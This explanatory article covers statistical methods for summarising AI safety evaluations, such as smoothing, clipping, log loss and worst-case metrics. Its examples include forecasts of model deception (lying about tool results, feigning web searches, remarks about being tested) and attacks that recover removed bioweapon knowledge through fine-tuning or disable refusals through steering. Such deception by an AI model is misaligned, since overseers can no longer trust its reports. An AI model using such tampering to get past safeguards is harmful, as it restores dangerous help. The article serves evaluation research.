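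If a test has N trials and the true failure rate is p, the standard error of the measured rate, as a proportion of p, is √((1 − p)/(Np)). For small p this is about 1/√(Np), where Np is the expected number of failures. A relative error of 20 per cent therefore requires about 25 expected failures, or about 25,000 trials for a rate of 1 in 1,000. When p is below 1/N, the typical error is larger than p itself, and guessing zero would be more accurate. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) compares sampling with a method that calculates the probability of rare outputs from a small neural network's weights. Sampling became worse than a guess of zero below 1/N, while the other method kept its relative error under 30 per cent for probabilities 100 times lower. The paper's guarantees cover networks with random weights,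 so nobody can yet use the method to measure rare misbehaviour in a trained language model.

**Smoothing** avoids zeros by adding a small amount to each count. For K failures in N trials, two standard versions are

Jeffreys estimate = (K + ½) / (N + 1)

Laplace estimate = (K + 1) / (N + 2)

Williams and colleagues chose the Jeffreys version because it adds half as much. Either version makes the ratio finite, but the choice can largely determine its value. If one method fails in 3 of 100 trials and another in none, the ratio is 7 with Jeffreys smoothing and 4 with Laplace smoothing. The data are compatible with a much larger ratio and also with no difference, so neither figure measures how much better the second method is.

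Smoothing can also create a difference where nobody observed one. If one method has no failures in 100 trials and another has none in 1,000, their Jeffreys estimates are 0.50 per cent and 0.05 per cent. The ratio is about 10 only because the tests had different lengths. Comparing methods on equal numbers of trials removes this effect. So does adding up the failures over all conditions before dividing, as Smith recommended, because a total is less likely to be zero.

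**Clipping** limits the ratios themselves. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *fev-bench*, did this in a benchmark of 100 tasks for programs that forecast time series, such as energy demand or retail sales. They divide a program's error on each task by that of a simple baseline, which repeats the values from the previous season. Any ratio below 0.01 becomes 0.01, and any ratio above 100 becomes 100. Their skill score is then

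skill score = 1 − geometric mean of the clipped error ratios

A score of 0.3 means the program's errors are typically 30 per cent smaller than the baseline's. Shchur and colleagues report a win rate alongside this score.

Clipping stops one extreme ratio from deciding the result, but it also hides real differences. If the baseline misbehaves in 0.01 per cent of trials, a method that misbehaves in 2 per cent has a ratio of 200 and one that misbehaves in 5 per cent has a ratio of 500. Clipping reduces both ratios to 100, so the methods tie. With a baseline rate of 1 per cent, the ratios would be 2 and 5, and clipping would leave them unchanged. The ranking can therefore depend on the baseline again. Shchur and colleagues note that they guarantee a ranking independent of the baseline only while every ratio stays within the clipping limits.

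The limits of 0.01 and 100 are also very wide for a small study. One ratio of 100 among 100 tasks multiplies the geometric mean by 100^(1/100), or 1.05. Among ten conditions it multiplies the mean by 1.58, enough to outweigh a 35 per cent reduction in every other condition. Researchers with few conditions need either narrower limits or a separate report of the extreme cases.

Shchur and colleagues give a program the baseline's error on any task where it crashes or runs out of time, so the ratio of the two errors is 1. This is reasonable if users would then fall back on the baseline. For a safety method, this rule would treat a failure to run as harmless, and a method would score better by crashing on tasks where it would have done worse than the baseline.

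### Small headroom

Dividing by headroom causes the same trouble at the top of the scale. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, compared five ways of steering a model's internal signals. They tried to reduce social bias and hallucination (false or unsupported statements), and also to suppress refusals of harmful requests, as a test of how easily an attacker could disable a model's safeguards. A method's effectiveness for one target is the average, over the datasets for that target, of

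(score with steering − score without steering) / (1 − score without steering)

Siu and colleagues divide each gain by the headroom because a gain is harder to achieve when a model already does well. This changes how much each dataset counts when they average over datasets. A point gained on a dataset where the model starts at 98 per cent counts 25 times as much as a point gained on one where it starts at 50 per cent. For a single model and dataset, the division can't change which method is best, because every method's gain is divided by the same number.

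Suppose that steering raises the score on one dataset from 50 to 70 per cent and lowers it on another from 98 to 96 per cent. The shares of headroom are +0.4 and −1.0, so the average effectiveness is −0.3, which would suggest that the method is harmful. But the average score has risen by nine points, and the total number of failures has fallen by 35 per cent if the datasets are equally large. On a test with 100 questions, two more wrong answers would be enough to produce the −1.0. The share also cannot exceed 1 but has no lower limit, and it is undefined if the model starts with a perfect score.

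Education researchers have used the same formula for decades to measure how much students learn from a course, and they call it normalised gain. Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2016), in *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains*, compared it with Cohen's d, which divides the gain by the standard deviation of the scores, using results from 4,551 students in 89 science and mathematics courses. They concluded that normalised gain is biased in favour of groups with high starting scores, and that the two measures can lead to different conclusions about which groups benefit. Some earlier work had found the opposite bias. So dividing by headroom doesn't guarantee a fair comparison between groups, or models, that start from different levels.

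Siu and colleagues measure side effects as the root mean square of the raw changes in score on all datasets outside the target. They explain that dividing by headroom would make a one-point change from a baseline of 99 per cent look as large as a 100-point change from zero. This is a good reason not to divide, and it also applies to their measure of effectiveness. A drawback of squaring is that it counts an unplanned improvement as much as an equally large deterioration.

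Siu and colleagues also divide effectiveness by side effects to describe the trade-off between them, which adds another ratio with a small denominator. On the model Qwen-2.5-7B, the method ACE scores 9.7 on this ratio for suppressing refusals, and the method LAT scores 8.4 for reducing bias. The scores are similar even though ACE closed more than half of the available gap and no method closed as much as a fifth of the gap for bias. LAT's ratio is high because its side effects were very small. They point out that LAT's effectiveness was low in absolute terms, which a reader who saw only the ratio would miss.

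### Quantiles, interquartile means and performance profiles

Very different sets of results can have the same average, whichever type of average is used. Reporting quantiles is a simple remedy. For instance, a set of forecasts might have a median symmetric error of 1.5 and a 90th percentile of 8. Most of these forecasts are useful, but one in ten is wrong by a factor of eight or more.

Agarwal and colleagues examined the mean and the median for their video-game programs. They rescaled scores so that random play gets 0 and an average human gets 1. Two of the programs scored above 50 on one game, James Bond. A score of 50 on one game adds 0.91 to a mean over 55 games, almost as much as human-level play on all 55 would.

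The median avoids this problem but ignores most of the data. A program could score zero on nearly half the games without changing its median. The median is also imprecise. Agarwal and colleagues trained five programs 100 times on each of 26 games, then drew smaller samples from these runs to simulate typical studies. They estimate that comparing medians reliably takes 50 to 100 runs per game, while most studies had three to ten. When they artificially raised one program's scores, detecting the improvement with the median took 25 runs for a 25 per cent increase and 100 runs for a 10 per cent increase.

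They recommend the interquartile mean instead. It pools the runs from all tasks, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. Extreme scores can't dominate it, and it detected the same improvements as the median with far fewer runs.

This resistance to extremes is a serious drawback for safety research. If we discard each method's lowest and highest rates in the six-condition table, A averages 6.25 per cent and B 7.25 per cent, so A looks better, but we have discarded the condition in which A misbehaves 38 per cent of the time. An outlier may be the most important result in a safety test, even if in a video game it may only reflect how the game is scored. The interquartile mean suits cases where extreme values come from noise or an arbitrary scale, and a safety team that uses it should look at the discarded values.

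Another of their measures, the optimality gap, transfers better. It is the average amount by which scores fall short of a target, with no extra credit for scores above it. A safety version would average the amount by which misbehaviour exceeds a tolerated rate. If the tolerated rate is 10 per cent, A exceeds it by 28 points in only one condition, and B exceeds it by 2 points in only one condition. Averaged over the six conditions, the excess is 4.7 points for A and 0.3 for B. The result depends on the tolerated rate, so researchers should fix it before they see the data.

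A performance profile shows the whole distribution. For every possible score τ (tau, though not the between-condition spread for which statisticians use the same letter), it plots the share of runs that score above τ. For misbehaviour, where lower is better, the equivalent is the share of conditions in which the rate is at most τ. These are some points on the profiles of A and B:

| Highest tolerated rate | Conditions where A meets it | Conditions where B meets it |
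|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| 9% | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| 10% | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 12% | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 38% | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

If one method's curve is never below the other's and is above it somewhere, that method is at least as good at every threshold, and most reasonable summaries will rank it higher. Here the curves cross. A does at least as well for any tolerated rate below 12 per cent, and B does better from 12 per cent to just below 38. A team that can accept nothing above 5 per cent would find A acceptable in more conditions, while a team that mainly wants to avoid rates above 15 per cent would choose B.

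Agarwal and colleagues found that profiles often cross in real data. In their comparison of programs on 55 Atari games, IQN had more runs than Rainbow above twice the human score, but fewer above lower thresholds. Rankings also differed between the interquartile mean and the optimality gap. Recent programs had improved on average but seemed to do worse on the games where they were still below human level, which a single average would have hidden.

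Profiles don't show which condition produced which result, so two methods can have identical profiles and fail in entirely different conditions. A plot of the ratio or difference in each condition keeps the results paired, so it is useful alongside a profile. With only six conditions, it is simpler to print all the results.

### When to count incidents

The absolute difference is the right scale for a decision if the harm from misbehaviour grows with the number of incidents. Suppose one method reduces misbehaviour from 0.02 to 0.01 per cent in one condition, and another reduces it from 20 to 15 per cent in a second. The first method has the better ratio (0.50 against 0.75), but in 100,000 conversations of each kind it prevents 10 incidents, while the second prevents 5,000. Data from Williams and colleagues show a similar contrast. Between two releases, extremist content rose 17.9-fold and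 harassment 2.2-fold, but per 100,000 responses there were about 2 more cases of extremist content and 38 more of harassment.

Incidents can also differ in severity. Ten cases of detailed help with a biological weapon would be worse than 5,000 rude answers. Accounting for this requires weighting each incident by its harm. A ratio doesn't do this either, because it reflects how rare a failure is rather than how bad it is.

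Ratios are still useful for predicting effects in new conditions, because some methods change rates by a similar proportion everywhere. For example, a filter that blocks 80 per cent of harmful answers lowers a rate of 10 per cent to 2 and a rate of 1 per cent to 0.2. The error ratio is 0.2 in both cases, but the absolute reductions are 8 and 0.8 points. In a new setting where 3 per cent of answers are harmful, applying the ratio gives a predicted reduction of 2.4 points, or 2,400 fewer harmful answers in every 100,000. Subtracting the average absolute reduction, 4.4 points, would give a rate below zero. A researcher can check whether ratios or differences vary less across the tested conditions, use the more stable measure to predict the effect, and convert the prediction into a number of incidents before choosing a method.

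## Can one safety study yield different verdicts under different summaries?

A study's overall verdict can depend on whether its results are summarised as proportional differences or as numbers of incidents. In their study of OpenAI's models, Williams and colleagues published the forecast and the measured rate for every category of misbehaviour, so readers can recalculate the result under other summaries. Their forecasting method does better under some summaries, while assuming that nothing will change does better under others.

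### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Developers usually test a model before release with prompts chosen to provoke misbehaviour. These tests can show what might go wrong, but not how often it will happen in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues estimate that frequency with deployment simulation. They randomly sample messages that users sent to the current ChatGPT model, keep the conversation up to each message, and have the unreleased model write the next response. A separate model grades these responses for known kinds of misbehaviour, and the share it flags is the forecast. After release, the same grader measures the rate in real conversations. OpenAI later used the method on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks to assess GPT-6 Astra, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*.

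The main test in the study concerned GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. Williams and colleagues simulated it on conversations with its predecessor, GPT-5.2, and compared the forecast rates of 20 categories of misbehaviour with the rates in about 700,000 real conversations. The categories are the conditions here, and the methods being compared are ways of forecasting. Eleven categories are kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, extremism and help with violent crime. Most of the other nine are forms of deception, such as fabricating facts or lying about a tool's results. One of these is calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. All the categories are rare. Fabricated facts, the most common, appeared in 322 of every 100,000 responses.

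Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two baselines. The previous-rate baseline assumes that each kind of misbehaviour will be as common with GPT-5.4 as it was with GPT-5.2. The other baseline uses Challenging Prompts, an OpenAI test of real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Misbehaviour is far more common in this test than in ordinary use, so the researchers had to convert the rates. For each category, they fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the test rate and the actual rate for three earlier models, then used it to predict GPT-5.4's actual rate. Three points are very few for fitting a line, and this baseline covers only nine categories of disallowed content.

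### The registered hypotheses and the results

Before looking at the outcomes, Williams and colleagues publicly registered three hypotheses. H1 was that the simulation's forecasts would be more accurate than the previous rates, and H2 that they would be more accurate than the forecasts from Challenging Prompts. They chose to test both by comparing mean log loss, a measure of forecasting error, with a one-sided sign-flip test across categories. H3 was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 3 of every 100,000 responses. An automated audit found none, which supports H3 if the audit catches every kind of misbehaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample. The evidence for that assumption is a single earlier case, in which the same kind of audit would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1.

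The results for the first two hypotheses depend on the summary:

| Summary | Simulation against previous rate | Simulation against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Categories in which the simulation was closer | 11 of 20 | 6 of 9 |
| Mean log loss of the simulation | higher (p = 0.66) | lower (p = 0.047) |
| Closer where the actual rate changed at least 1.5-fold | 8 of 11 | 4 of 4 |
| Closer where the actual rate changed less | 3 of 9 | 2 of 5 |

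Williams and colleagues conclude that the data don't support H1. They don't count the H2 result as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the baseline after seeing the outcomes. Two other figures support opposite verdicts. Across 60 forecasts for three releases, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but the forecast for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low.

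### Why common categories dominate the log loss

Suppose that K of N responses misbehave and the forecast rate is p. Then

log loss = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

This is large when the forecast made the observed responses seem improbable, and smallest when p equals the observed rate, q = K/N. For rare events, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the loss is about p − q ln p. Let c be the forecast divided by the observed rate. If we subtract the loss of a perfect forecast, we get

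excess log loss ≈ q(c − 1 − ln c)

The part in brackets depends only on the proportional error, so it is 0.19 for any forecast that is half the true rate. The loss multiplies this by q, so the same proportional error produces a larger loss in a more common category. Harassment occurred in 63.4 of every 100,000 responses and unsafe answers about self-harm in 3.7, so forecasting half the true rate produces about 17 times as much loss for harassment as for self-harm.

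Statisticians have described this problem for other scores. *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (2019) explains that observations contribute unequally to an average if the score depends on their scale. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) describes the result as an implicit ranking of forecast locations by importance. In the GPT-5.4 study, the implicit ranking is by frequency, so an error about fabricated facts counts far more than a proportionally equal error about extremism.

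The formula also penalizes overestimates more than underestimates by the same factor. A forecast of double the true rate has a bracket of 0.31, against 0.19 for a forecast of half the true rate, and the gap widens as errors grow. Remarks by the model that it was being tested were 4.7 times as common with GPT-5.2 as with GPT-5.4, so the previous-rate forecast for this category was 4.7 times too high. The bracket for that error is 2.14, slightly more than the 2.08 for the simulation's 21-fold underestimate of calculator hacking, though a safety team would normally consider the underestimate much worse.

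### Three categories decide the comparison

Williams and colleagues list the difference in log loss between the simulation and the previous rate for each category. A positive difference means the simulation did worse. Rates are per 100,000 responses.

| Category | Actual rate | Simulation | Previous rate | Difference in log loss (× 10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | 267.7 | +99.6 |
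| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 | +57.0 |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | 65.0 | −97.4 |
| The other 17 categories together | | | | +5.3 |
| Total | | | | +64.6 |

These three categories account for 81 per cent of the total absolute difference in log loss. If the simulation had beaten the baseline in all the other 17, by margins of the same size as those observed, it would have won 18 of the 20 categories, but its mean log loss would still only have matched the baseline's.

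Calculator hacking is the most conspicuous error, and its difference equals 88 per cent of the total difference. Removing it still leaves the previous rate ahead by 7.6 units, but removing fabricated facts instead puts the simulation ahead by 35. The simulation was wrong by a factor of only 2.5 for fabricated facts, but that category is about nine times as common as calculator hacking.

Removing a category is different from forecasting it correctly. A perfect forecast for calculator hacking would have beaten the previous rate, which was itself three times too low, by about 17 units, and the simulation would then have had the lower mean loss. Such an improvement may be possible. When Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on its own recent conversations, they found that most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments rather than from changes in what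 users asked. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold in a perfectly realistic environment, and they have since changed the part of the software they suspect. The method is therefore worth testing again, but H1 concerned the forecasts they actually made.

### Summaries of the proportional error

Williams and colleagues say they care less about absolute errors than about large proportional ones, which can greatly change how much harm to expect, so they describe most results using the symmetric multiplicative error. They chose log loss for the hypothesis tests because it matches how the data arise: each response either shows misbehavior or doesn't. Log loss is also a proper score, meaning that forecasters minimize their expected loss by stating the rate they believe.

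So the registered test gives most weight to common categories, although the researchers' stated concern is with proportional errors in any category. Yet the symmetric error doesn't produce a single verdict either. These figures for GPT-5.4 come from the published rates, which are rounded:

| Symmetric multiplicative error over 20 categories | Simulation | Previous rate |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1.47 | 1.53 |
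| Geometric mean | 1.75 | 1.80 |
| Arithmetic mean | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Largest | 21 | 5 |

The median and the geometric mean slightly favour the simulation. The arithmetic mean favours the previous rate, but only because of calculator hacking.

Williams and colleagues consider the symmetric error poorly suited to statistical testing, but the sign-flip test they used for log loss also works for the logarithm of the symmetric error. It gives a one-sided p of about 0.4. A one-sided sign test on the 11 wins in 20 gives 0.41. Which forecast is ahead therefore depends on the summary, but every test across all 20 categories shows that the lead could easily be due to chance.

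The much more favourable-looking correlation of 0.91 mainly shows that common kinds of misbehaviour stay common and rare ones stay rare. For the 20 categories of GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the previous rate. A correlation on a logarithmic scale is also unaffected by constant bias, so it would be the same if every forecast were ten times too low.

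### Choosing categories by how much they changed

The simulation looks best in the categories where the actual rate changed at least 1.5-fold. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes these categories as the most important to get right, and compares the simulation's rate forecasts with the previous rate only for this group. A good argument for this focus is that a forecast that always predicts no change can be accurate on average but never show that a model has become more dangerous.

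When the previous rate serves as the forecast, its error equals the size of the change. By definition, then, this baseline is wrong by at least 1.5-fold in every category with a large change and by less than that in the others. A forecaster who was wrong by a factor of 1.45 in all 20 categories would beat the previous rate in all 11 categories with large changes and lose in the other nine. That contrast would be sharper than the simulation's, which beat the previous rate in 8 of 11 and 3 of 9, although the forecaster is equally accurate in both groups. Williams and colleagues attribute the simulation's contrast partly to a fixed bias, which matters most when the true change is small. They may be right, but an ordinary amount of error would produce the same pattern.

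The eight wins still contain some information. Moving the previous rates up or down at random would beat leaving them unchanged in at most about half of the categories with large changes, because half of the moves would be in the wrong direction. Eight wins in 11 is better than that, but a one-sided sign test gives p = 0.11.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows how selecting cases by their outcome can reward a bad forecaster. In one of its simulations, an ideal forecaster uses all the available information, and an "extremist" adds 2.5 to every ideal forecast. Over 10,000 cases, the average error is 0.64 for the ideal forecaster and 2.51 for the extremist. Among only the highest 5 per cent of outcomes, the extremist does better, with an error of 1.16 against 1.35. Very high outcomes usually include some unpredictable upward variation, so even ideal forecasts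 tend to be too low for them. Similarly, if developers judged forecasts only where rates changed a lot, forecasters would have a reason to exaggerate every change.

Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping cases by the forecast instead. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, gives the same advice, using supermarket sales as an example. A good forecast for a slow-selling item might be 0.5 sales a day. That forecast is too high on every day when nobody buys the item, but this doesn't mean it is biased. A fair check is whether all the items with a forecast near 0.5 sell about 0.5 a day on average.

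For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted a change of at least 1.5-fold from the previous rate in eight categories, which a developer can identify before release. The simulation was closer than the previous rate in four of them: lying about tools, help with violent wrongdoing, awareness of being tested, and needless requests for confirmation. It was further away for harassment, fabricated facts, calculator hacking, and claims of real-world experience. Extremism, where the simulation was also closer, is so near the threshold that it might qualify if the figures were not rounded. Even five of nine would be no evidence that developers should trust the simulation more when it predicts a large change.

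Seven of the 11 large changes were increases, and the simulation missed six of them. It predicted a rise of at least 1.5-fold over the previous rate only for lying about tools. Comparing simulated rates for both models would have worked better, because any bias that affects both cancels. The simulated rate of hateful content rose from 14.3 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 to 25.1 for GPT-5.4, and the rate of extremist content rose from 0.8 to 1.3, so both would have passed the threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) took the pre-release estimates as a further sign that "very significant increases" in misbehaviour were unlikely. Extremist content then rose about fivefold and calculator hacking about threefold, though both remained rare.

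### The comparison with Challenging Prompts

Selecting large changes also disadvantages Challenging Prompts, though less directly. In three of the four categories with large changes, its forecast happened to be close to the previous rate. For hateful content, for example, it forecast 18.6 per 100,000, while the previous rate was 17.9 and the actual rate was 39.0.

In the fourth category, extremism, none of the three earlier models had produced any in the test. The line was therefore fitted only to the small amounts that smoothing adds to zero counts, and it forecast a rate of 0.1 per 100,000 when the actual rate was 4.6. The simulation's win here shows that the baseline was unusable for extremism, but it is little evidence of how well the simulation works.

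The simulation's lower mean log loss compared with Challenging Prompts comes mostly from categories outside the group with large changes. Sexual content and non-violent wrongdoing account for about three quarters of the difference, and the rate of each changed by only about 1.2-fold. For non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe responses in the Challenging Prompts test, from which the fitted line produced a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000. The actual rate was 11.4. The simulation forecast 12.0, but using the previous rate of 13.3 as the forecast would also have been far more accurate than 0.7.

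With so few categories, the p-value of 0.047 is fragile. It means 24 of the 512 possible sign combinations favour the simulation at least as much as the real result does. Leaving out any one of sexual content, non-violent wrongdoing or extremism doubles the p-value to 0.094. A one-sided sign test on the simulation's wins in six of the nine categories gives 0.25.

Forecasts of direction provide better evidence for the simulation. Over three releases, there were 13 cases in which the actual rate of a category covered by Challenging Prompts changed at least 1.5-fold. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts in seven. Selecting large changes distorts this comparison less, because random guessing would still be right half the time. But three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were ties for extremism, where the test found nothing for either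 model and so showed no change. Without those ties, it was right in seven of ten cases. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and Challenging Prompts nine times.

### What registration and the corrections add

With so many defensible summaries, researchers could easily choose one after seeing which gives the result they want. Registering a summary in advance limits this freedom. Williams and colleagues had registered mean log loss over all categories, so they had to report that H1 failed, even though the win rate was 73 per cent in the categories with large changes. Those win counts were descriptive and had no registered test.

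They also published how the results changed as they revised the forecasts and corrected errors. Williams and colleagues give these figures, in which a negative difference in log loss favours the simulation:

| Version | Hypothesis | Wins | Mean difference in log loss (× 10⁻⁵) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecasts, 6 March | H1 | 11 of 20 | +4.8 | 0.64 |
| | H2 | 7 of 9 | −5.8 | 0.13 |
| Revised forecasts, 20 April | H1 | 12 of 20 | −7.8 | 0.20 |
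| | H2 | 8 of 9 | −9.2 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | H1 | 11 of 20 | +3.2 | 0.66 |
| | H2 | 6 of 9 | −6.1 | 0.047 |

The revised forecasts came from a more realistic version of the simulation. OpenAI had already released GPT-5.4 by then, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April, so they could not have adjusted the forecasts to fit the results. The revision changed only the forecasts, not the categories, hypotheses or tests.

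The researchers found two errors after seeing the outcomes. One was in H1, where the previous rate of fabricated facts had been entered as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Correcting it reduced the simulation's wins by one but reversed the sign of the mean difference. Judged by the win count alone, the correction would have seemed unimportant, but the mean log loss was very sensitive to a mistake in the most common category. A calculation with the excess-loss formula confirms that this correction explains the whole change for H1 between the second and third versions.

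For H2, the researchers had miscalculated the forecasts from Challenging Prompts. Correcting the error improved the baseline and raised the p-value from 0.006 to 0.047. The final version has one fewer win than the first version, but its p-value is lower (0.047 compared with 0.13) because the test also depends on the sizes of the differences.

Both corrections made OpenAI's own method look worse, so there is little reason to suspect that the researchers chose them to get a better result. But a confirmatory test requires fixing the whole analysis in advance, and the researchers might have searched less hard for errors if the first results had looked different. They therefore present the final result for H2 as exploratory.

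Even with registration, the 20 categories are also not 20 independent tests, because they all concern one release and share the same simulation software and sample of conversations. The simulation's nine largest errors were all underestimates, which suggests a common cause. A claim that simulation will improve forecasts for future models needs to be replicated across releases, and GPT-5.4 is the only release for which Williams and colleagues made forecasts without knowing the outcomes.

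## When should the worst condition decide?

The summaries so far combine results from many conditions, so good results in some can make up for a bad result in another. Worst-case reporting prevents this by comparing methods only on their worst results. In the six-condition table, it ranks method B above method A because B's worst rate is 12 per cent and A's is 38 per cent, even though A does better in five of the six conditions.

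### Arguments for and against

The argument for judging a method by its worst condition is strongest when an adversary chooses the condition. Suppose a developer trains a model not to help with biological weapons and then publishes its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Someone who wants that help can try ten ways of undoing the training and use whichever works. Nine failed attempts don't make the successful one less dangerous, so an average over all ten is a poor measure of the risk. The rule also makes sense without an adversary if a single failure would be intolerable, because good behaviour in other conditions can't compensate for a mass-casualty accident.

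One objection to judging methods by their worst condition is that it ignores how often each condition arises. A condition that arises once in a million conversations can determine the verdict as easily as one that arises every day. For rude answers or small factual errors, a count of incidents weighted by harm is usually a better guide.

The rule can also favour useless methods. A method that makes a model produce only gibberish has an excellent worst case, because the model never gives dangerous advice. The result also depends on which conditions the researchers tried. A method that survives five weak attacks can look safer than one that survives forty-nine of fifty strong ones.

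### Four measures of the worst case

The simplest measure is the rate of misbehaviour in the worst condition tested. If the conditions are different attacks on the same requests, researchers can also take the worst attack for each request separately. Let yᵢₐ be 1 if attack a succeeds on request i and 0 if it fails. With n requests,

worst attack = largest value, over all attacks a, of (y₁ₐ + … + yₙₐ) / n

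worst attack per example = (number of requests on which at least one attack succeeds) / n

If two attacks each succeed on 30 of 100 requests, the worst attack has a success rate of 30 per cent. The per-example rate, which counts a request if either attack succeeds on it, is 30 per cent if both succeed on the same requests and 60 per cent if they succeed on different ones. This rate is suitable when the attacker can recognise success, for example by running malware to see if it works. It is a poor measure for multiple-choice tests, because a model that guesses independently among four options under each of eleven attacks has a 96 per cent chance (1 − 0.75¹¹) of getting a question right at least once.

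Worst-group accuracy applies the same idea to groups of test items. If a model answers 95 per cent of questions correctly in English, 90 per cent in Spanish and 60 per cent in Japanese, its worst-group accuracy is 60 per cent.

The mean of the worst fraction, which financial analysts call conditional value at risk, is a compromise between the average and the worst case. The analyst chooses a fraction and averages the results in that share of conditions, starting from the worst. For methods A and B, this gives:

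| Conditions included | Method A (%) | Method B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Worst one of six | 38.0 | 12.0 |
| Worst two | 23.5 | 11.0 |
| Worst three | 18.0 | 10.0 |
| All six | 11.0 | 7.5 |

### Removing hazardous knowledge

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) show in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* how much the worst case can depend on what an attacker can do. They studied unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct to remove biology knowledge that might help someone make a weapon. They saved eight versions of the model per method and added one publicly released model, for a total of 65 models.

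They measured the remaining knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a four-option multiple-choice test on which guessing gives an accuracy of 0.25. They then tried to recover the knowledge with eleven attacks. Five were input attacks, which change only the text the model receives. The other six were tampering attacks, which change its weights or internal signals, for example by fine-tuning (further training) or pruning (removing some weights).

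Their combined measure rewards a method for removing hazardous knowledge and penalises it for damaging other abilities:

unlearning score = (fall in WMDP-Bio accuracy − fall in general usefulness) / (original WMDP-Bio accuracy − 0.25)

The original model scores 0 and a perfect method would score 1. General usefulness combines two multiple-choice tests with a test of written answers, which counts for half. The score uses accuracy before any attack. These are the results for the original model and five of the methods:

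| Method | Unlearning score | WMDP-Bio, no attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack | Written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| ELM | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| PB&J | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| RMU | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| TAR | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

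Representation rerouting has the best combined score and is a good choice for a company that keeps its weights secret. Outsiders can then change only the input, and the best input attack raised accuracy only from 0.26 to 0.28. If the weights are public, outsiders can change them too, and the relevant accuracy is 0.66, close to the original 0.70. ELM has almost the same combined score, but tampering recovered all the knowledge it had suppressed.

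TAR has by far the best worst case, at 0.36, but it scores only 0.12 for written answers. Che and colleagues also found that TAR models often had poor basic fluency. Ranking by worst case alone would therefore put a barely usable model first.

One way to avoid this is to calculate the unlearning score using the accuracy after the best tampering attack. With the rounded published figures, RMU then scores about 0.16, PB&J 0.12, representation rerouting 0.07 and TAR −0.09. RMU moves from fourth place to first, but no method comes close to 1. The table covers only the version of each method with the highest original score, so another version might have resisted tampering better.

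### Predicting attacks that nobody has tried

Evaluators can't test attacks that don't exist yet, so Che and colleagues asked whether tampering results could help them estimate how well an unfamiliar input attack would work. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning attack did at least as well as the best of the five input attacks. On 60 models, fine-tuning also did at least as well as a private input attack from the UK AI Security Institute that most of the researchers couldn't access.

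If fine-tuning can't recover the knowledge, an input attack probably can't either. But fine-tuning can succeed where input attacks fail. With representation rerouting, fine-tuning recovered most of the knowledge and input attacks recovered almost none. Fine-tuning results therefore give a cautious, and sometimes far too pessimistic, estimate of the risk from input attacks.

Che and colleagues also fitted linear models to predict the success of the best input attack from the results of a few other attacks, and tested the predictions on unlearning methods left out of the fitting. With four attacks as predictors, including tampering attacks improved the fit from 0.77 to 0.83, on a scale where 1 is perfect. When they predicted the average success of input attacks instead, including tampering attacks gave no consistent benefit. Their explanation is that input attacks exploit similar weaknesses,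 so they predict one another well on average, whereas tampering reveals different weaknesses. The best set of tests may therefore depend on whether researchers want to estimate an average or a worst case.

All 65 models derive from one base model, and 64 of them are successive versions produced by eight methods, so the effective sample size for a claim about unlearning methods is closer to eight than 65. Tampering success also didn't transfer well between tasks, as most results on WMDP-Bio were only weakly related to results on a separate biology test from the UK AI Security Institute.

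### Newer work on tampering

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether 21 models with public weights, including five with added defences, refused harmful requests. They used nine attacks and searched for the most effective settings of each attack on each model. They report the worst result across all attacks. They also report the average across malicious attacks, because it suggests how long an attacker might have to search.

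They also counted an attack only if it lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by at most 10 per cent. Without this limit, the most "harmful" version of the model Qwen3-8B answered only 18 per cent of the general questions correctly, down from 59 per cent, so it might comply with a dangerous request without being much help.

Even with the limit, the worst-case harmfulness score exceeded 0.74 out of 1 for every model. TAR again improved the worst case, by 0.12, but before any attack the model defended with TAR answered about 18 per cent of the general questions correctly, compared with 45 per cent for the undefended model. The average and the worst case can also improve by different amounts. Between the base version of Qwen3-4B and the version with additional training, the average score fell from 0.84 to 0.76, but the worst-case score fell only from 0.89 to 0.85.

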